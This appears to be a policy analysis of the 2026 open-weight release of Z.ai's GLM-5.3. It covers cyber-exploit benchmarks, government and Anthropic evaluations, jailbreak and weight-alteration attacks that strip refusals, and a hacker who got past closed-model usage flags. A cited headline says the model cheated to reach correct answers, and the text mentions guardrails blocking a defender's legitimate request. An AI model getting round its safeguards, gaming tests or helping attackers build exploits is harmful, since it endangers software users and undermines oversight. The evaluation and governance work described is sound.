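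Z.ai's own test results help explain the caution. The reporters Baptista and Chen compared them with Z.ai's figures for Mythos 5, a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that has no cybersecurity safeguards and is available only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark. It was much worse at turning flaws into *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to attack the software. In a timed test, it completed 105 exploit-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

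Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection to GLM-5.3. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists these as screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

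A researcher at Concordia AI said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. Concordia AI works with Z.ai, so the researcher is not a disinterested source, but the delay does seem to have been new. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. After the two-week delay, Z.ai published the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify, redistribute and sell it.

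During a delay like this, the developer can improve the model's refusals, and its partners can use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. The software fixes last after the release, but anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusals.

### What CAISI had found in GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the US government. In July it tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

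CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without an openly malicious purpose, GLM-5.2 never refused. Karne found a similar difference between blunt and indirect requests in Gemma.

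CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and notes that Z.ai's hosted service might have given different results. For the safeguard tests, it ran the American models as the public gets them, with their guard layers on. It did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Other open models had the same weakness. In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due for release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. Kimi K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2, but on a set of 41 flaws it never managed to run code of its choice on the target,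 the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

### Three scores on one benchmark

Those 41 flaws, all real vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, make up ExploitBench. A model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. Z.ai, CAISI and Anthropic all ran the benchmark on GLM-5.3, with very different results. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains how Z.ai scored the results, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) explains how CAISI and Anthropic counted.

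| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Partial credit, combined over three revisions of each task |
| CAISI, September | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% | Partial credit, best of three attempts |
| Anthropic, September | 50 of 410 (12%) | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) | Complete exploits only, every attempt |

Much of the spread comes from how successes are counted. If a model has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>. With *p* = 0.12 for every flaw, that is about 32%, and partial credit for unfinished exploits raises the score further. A model can therefore score 12% by Anthropic's method and several times as much by CAISI's.

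Anthropic announced the comparison model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, more than four months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, and gave it to selected defenders instead of releasing it publicly. The gap of six exploits between the two models could easily be due to chance. Even if all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a three-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a six-point lead for Mythos Preview. In September, CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models and placed it about four months behind on a combined measure. This is consistent with the exploit results, since GLM-5.3 was announced in August and roughly equaled a model from April.

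This agreement matters because Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3 and benefits if people think open weights are dangerous. CAISI has no competing product, although it belongs to a government with an interest in American AI. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports Anthropic's tests, quotes CAISI's judgement that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits was more than double that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

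Anthropic saw a second set of results as evidence that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. Each of the test's 100 tasks required a model to take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. This is weak evidence on its own because, with one attempt per task, a split of four successes to none between equally capable models would occur by chance about one time in eight.

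Anthropic's trials on real software are more persuasive. A researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a local copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour overseeing the model. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

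The security company Irregular tested the official GLM-5.3 weights in October on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

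In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had memorized in training contributed to the answer. A high score on well-known code could therefore overstate what a model can do with code it has never seen. Closed models also drew on memorized code, so this may not distort comparisons between models much.

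### Getting past the safeguards

As released, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Anthropic tried three ways to bypass these refusals, 50 times each, in a simulated environment. Vonk lists the results, and the table groups them by how much access an attacker needs.

| Access needed | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude through Anthropic's service |
|---|---|---|
| Sending ordinary messages | 64% | Refused |
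| More control over the model's text than Anthropic's service allows | 92% | Not possible |
| Altering the weights | 100% | Not possible |

The 64% success rate comes from only 50 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 76%. Even at the low end, an attacker who could only send messages would succeed half the time. GLM-5.2 had resisted public jailbreaks much better in CAISI's tests, but those tests used single questions with an obviously malicious purpose, whereas Anthropic asked GLM-5.3 to act in a simulated world. The difference in results may be due more to the type of task than to a decline between versions.

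Altering the weights took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of GPU time, or roughly $4,400, and it estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused only 2 to 12% of clearly harmful requests and did no worse on science questions than before. Altering a small model takes far less effort.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". That is fair when someone has the weights and a few thousand dollars, because the safeguards can do little to stop them. It is too strong for someone who simply types a harmful request, which the model usually refuses.

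### Comparing a download with a hosted service

Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic's service does not let users attempt two of the three attacks. This restriction protects the models, but it comes from Anthropic's control of the machines that run Claude and doesn't show that Claude's refusal training is harder to undo.

The remaining attack is a closer comparison, because anyone who can send messages can try it on either model. But a hosted Claude model has guard layers as well as refusal training, while a downloaded GLM-5.3 has only refusal training unless the operator adds a guard. The result therefore doesn't separate the contribution of Claude's training to its advantage from that of its guards. To separate them, a tester would have to repeat the attack with Claude's classifiers switched off, or with a good text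 guard in front of GLM-5.3.

The unequal comparison is still the useful one for someone deciding whether to release weights, because it matches what an attacker would face. But the result doesn't apply to every service that uses GLM-5.3. For example, an insurer that hosts the model behind a text guard and restricts what customers can send is in much the same position as Anthropic, except that the model's own refusals are weaker.

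For the capability tests, by contrast, CAISI and Anthropic both switched off the American models' guard layers to measure what the models could do. Most of the public can't use those models without the guard layers, so the gap in what an ordinary attacker can obtain can be large even when the gap in capability is small.

### After the weights were out

Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release, according to Vonk. Hugging Face removed one such model in October, and a company has sold access to an altered version.

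Paid access to an altered GLM-5.3 may matter more than another upload of the weights. The weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware, which most people who might misuse the model don't have. Customers of a company that sells access need neither the hardware nor the skill to alter the model. But a company has an address and payment records, so the authorities can find it more easily than an anonymous uploader.

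Z.ai could do little about any of this. Tse and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, while an update to an open model works only where people choose to install it. Stronger refusals in a later release would not change existing copies of GLM-5.3.

The GLM-5.3 release shows that altered copies of a model can circulate within days even when its developer delays the weights for safety and trains the model to refuse. A single release can't show whether a longer delay would have done more good. These assessments all took place in test environments, so they don't measure how much harm the model has caused. GLM-5.3 is also an extreme case. Few open models are as capable, and a less famous one might not attract altered copies or evaluators.

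### Who answers for an altered model

Vonk complains that whoever strips out the refusals and posts the result is "answerable to no one". Criminal law and platform rules still apply to them, but the EU's rules for AI developers mostly don't.

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties of a general-purpose model's provider include documenting the model and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a person who modifies a model becomes a provider. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the guidelines instead use a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk and 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models.

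Refusal removal falls far below the higher limit. Suppose Anthropic's 2,200 hours ran on processors that each performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the rated maximum of an Nvidia H100. The total would be

2,200 × 3,600 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

A third of 10<sup>25</sup> is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, more than 400 times the total. Even the limit for other models is about four times the total. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying question in the guidelines is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. A regulator could argue that removing the refusals changes the risk. But a rule based on computing power is much better suited to a company's expensive retraining of a model than to a small edit that removes a safeguard.

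### Release zones

If nobody can reliably control a model after its release, the developer has to decide beforehand whether to release it. Tse and colleagues propose release zones for this decision, bounded by yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safety measures, and red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes. Four factors help the developer judge how likely and severe the harm would be: where people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the result.

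Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set a lower capability threshold for concern for open models than for hosted ones, because a hosted model's guards and access controls reduce some of the risk. For example, Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 built exploits at about the same rate, but Anthropic could give its model only to chosen defenders and withdraw it later, while Z.ai could not withdraw GLM-5.3 once it had released the weights.

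The weak point is that the developer decides which zone its own model belongs in. Z.ai helped write the framework and had commercial reasons to publish GLM-5.3. Outside testing before the weights are released would be a useful check, and the trusted-access period was a natural time for it. CAISI's assessment appeared on 17 September, too late to affect the release, though it could still inform the public about the risk.

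### Hardening the targets

In June, before GLM-5.3 existed, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments should put less effort into guardrails and more into fixing the systems that attackers target. Uren called trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle", because open models were catching up quickly and their safeguards were easy to remove.

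Uren's main example involves closed models. A hacker with modest skills used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past all of them. Uren concludes that a model cannot distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate security work without information about the user's intent.

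Guards that are too strict also hurt defenders. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a recent breach involving OpenAI's models, guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2. Fixing a flaw doesn't require anyone to judge intentions, and it stops every attacker who relied on that flaw, whichever model they used.

But restricting models can give defenders time to harden targets, so the choice between the two is less stark than Uren suggests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable on narrow cyber tasks as a closed model from February, and closer to one from November 2025 on other tests. That lag of four to seven months gives defenders with access to closed models a chance to act first. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found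 more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. These discoveries protect systems only after maintainers write patches and operators install them, so the extra time helps only if they act quickly. A hospital that takes a year to update its systems gains little from a head start of a few months, and much less from Z.ai's two weeks.

The argument is also strongest for computer security, where defenders can repair the system under attack. It is weaker for fraud, because a bank can add checks against fraudulent payments but can't stop customers from believing a well-written letter.
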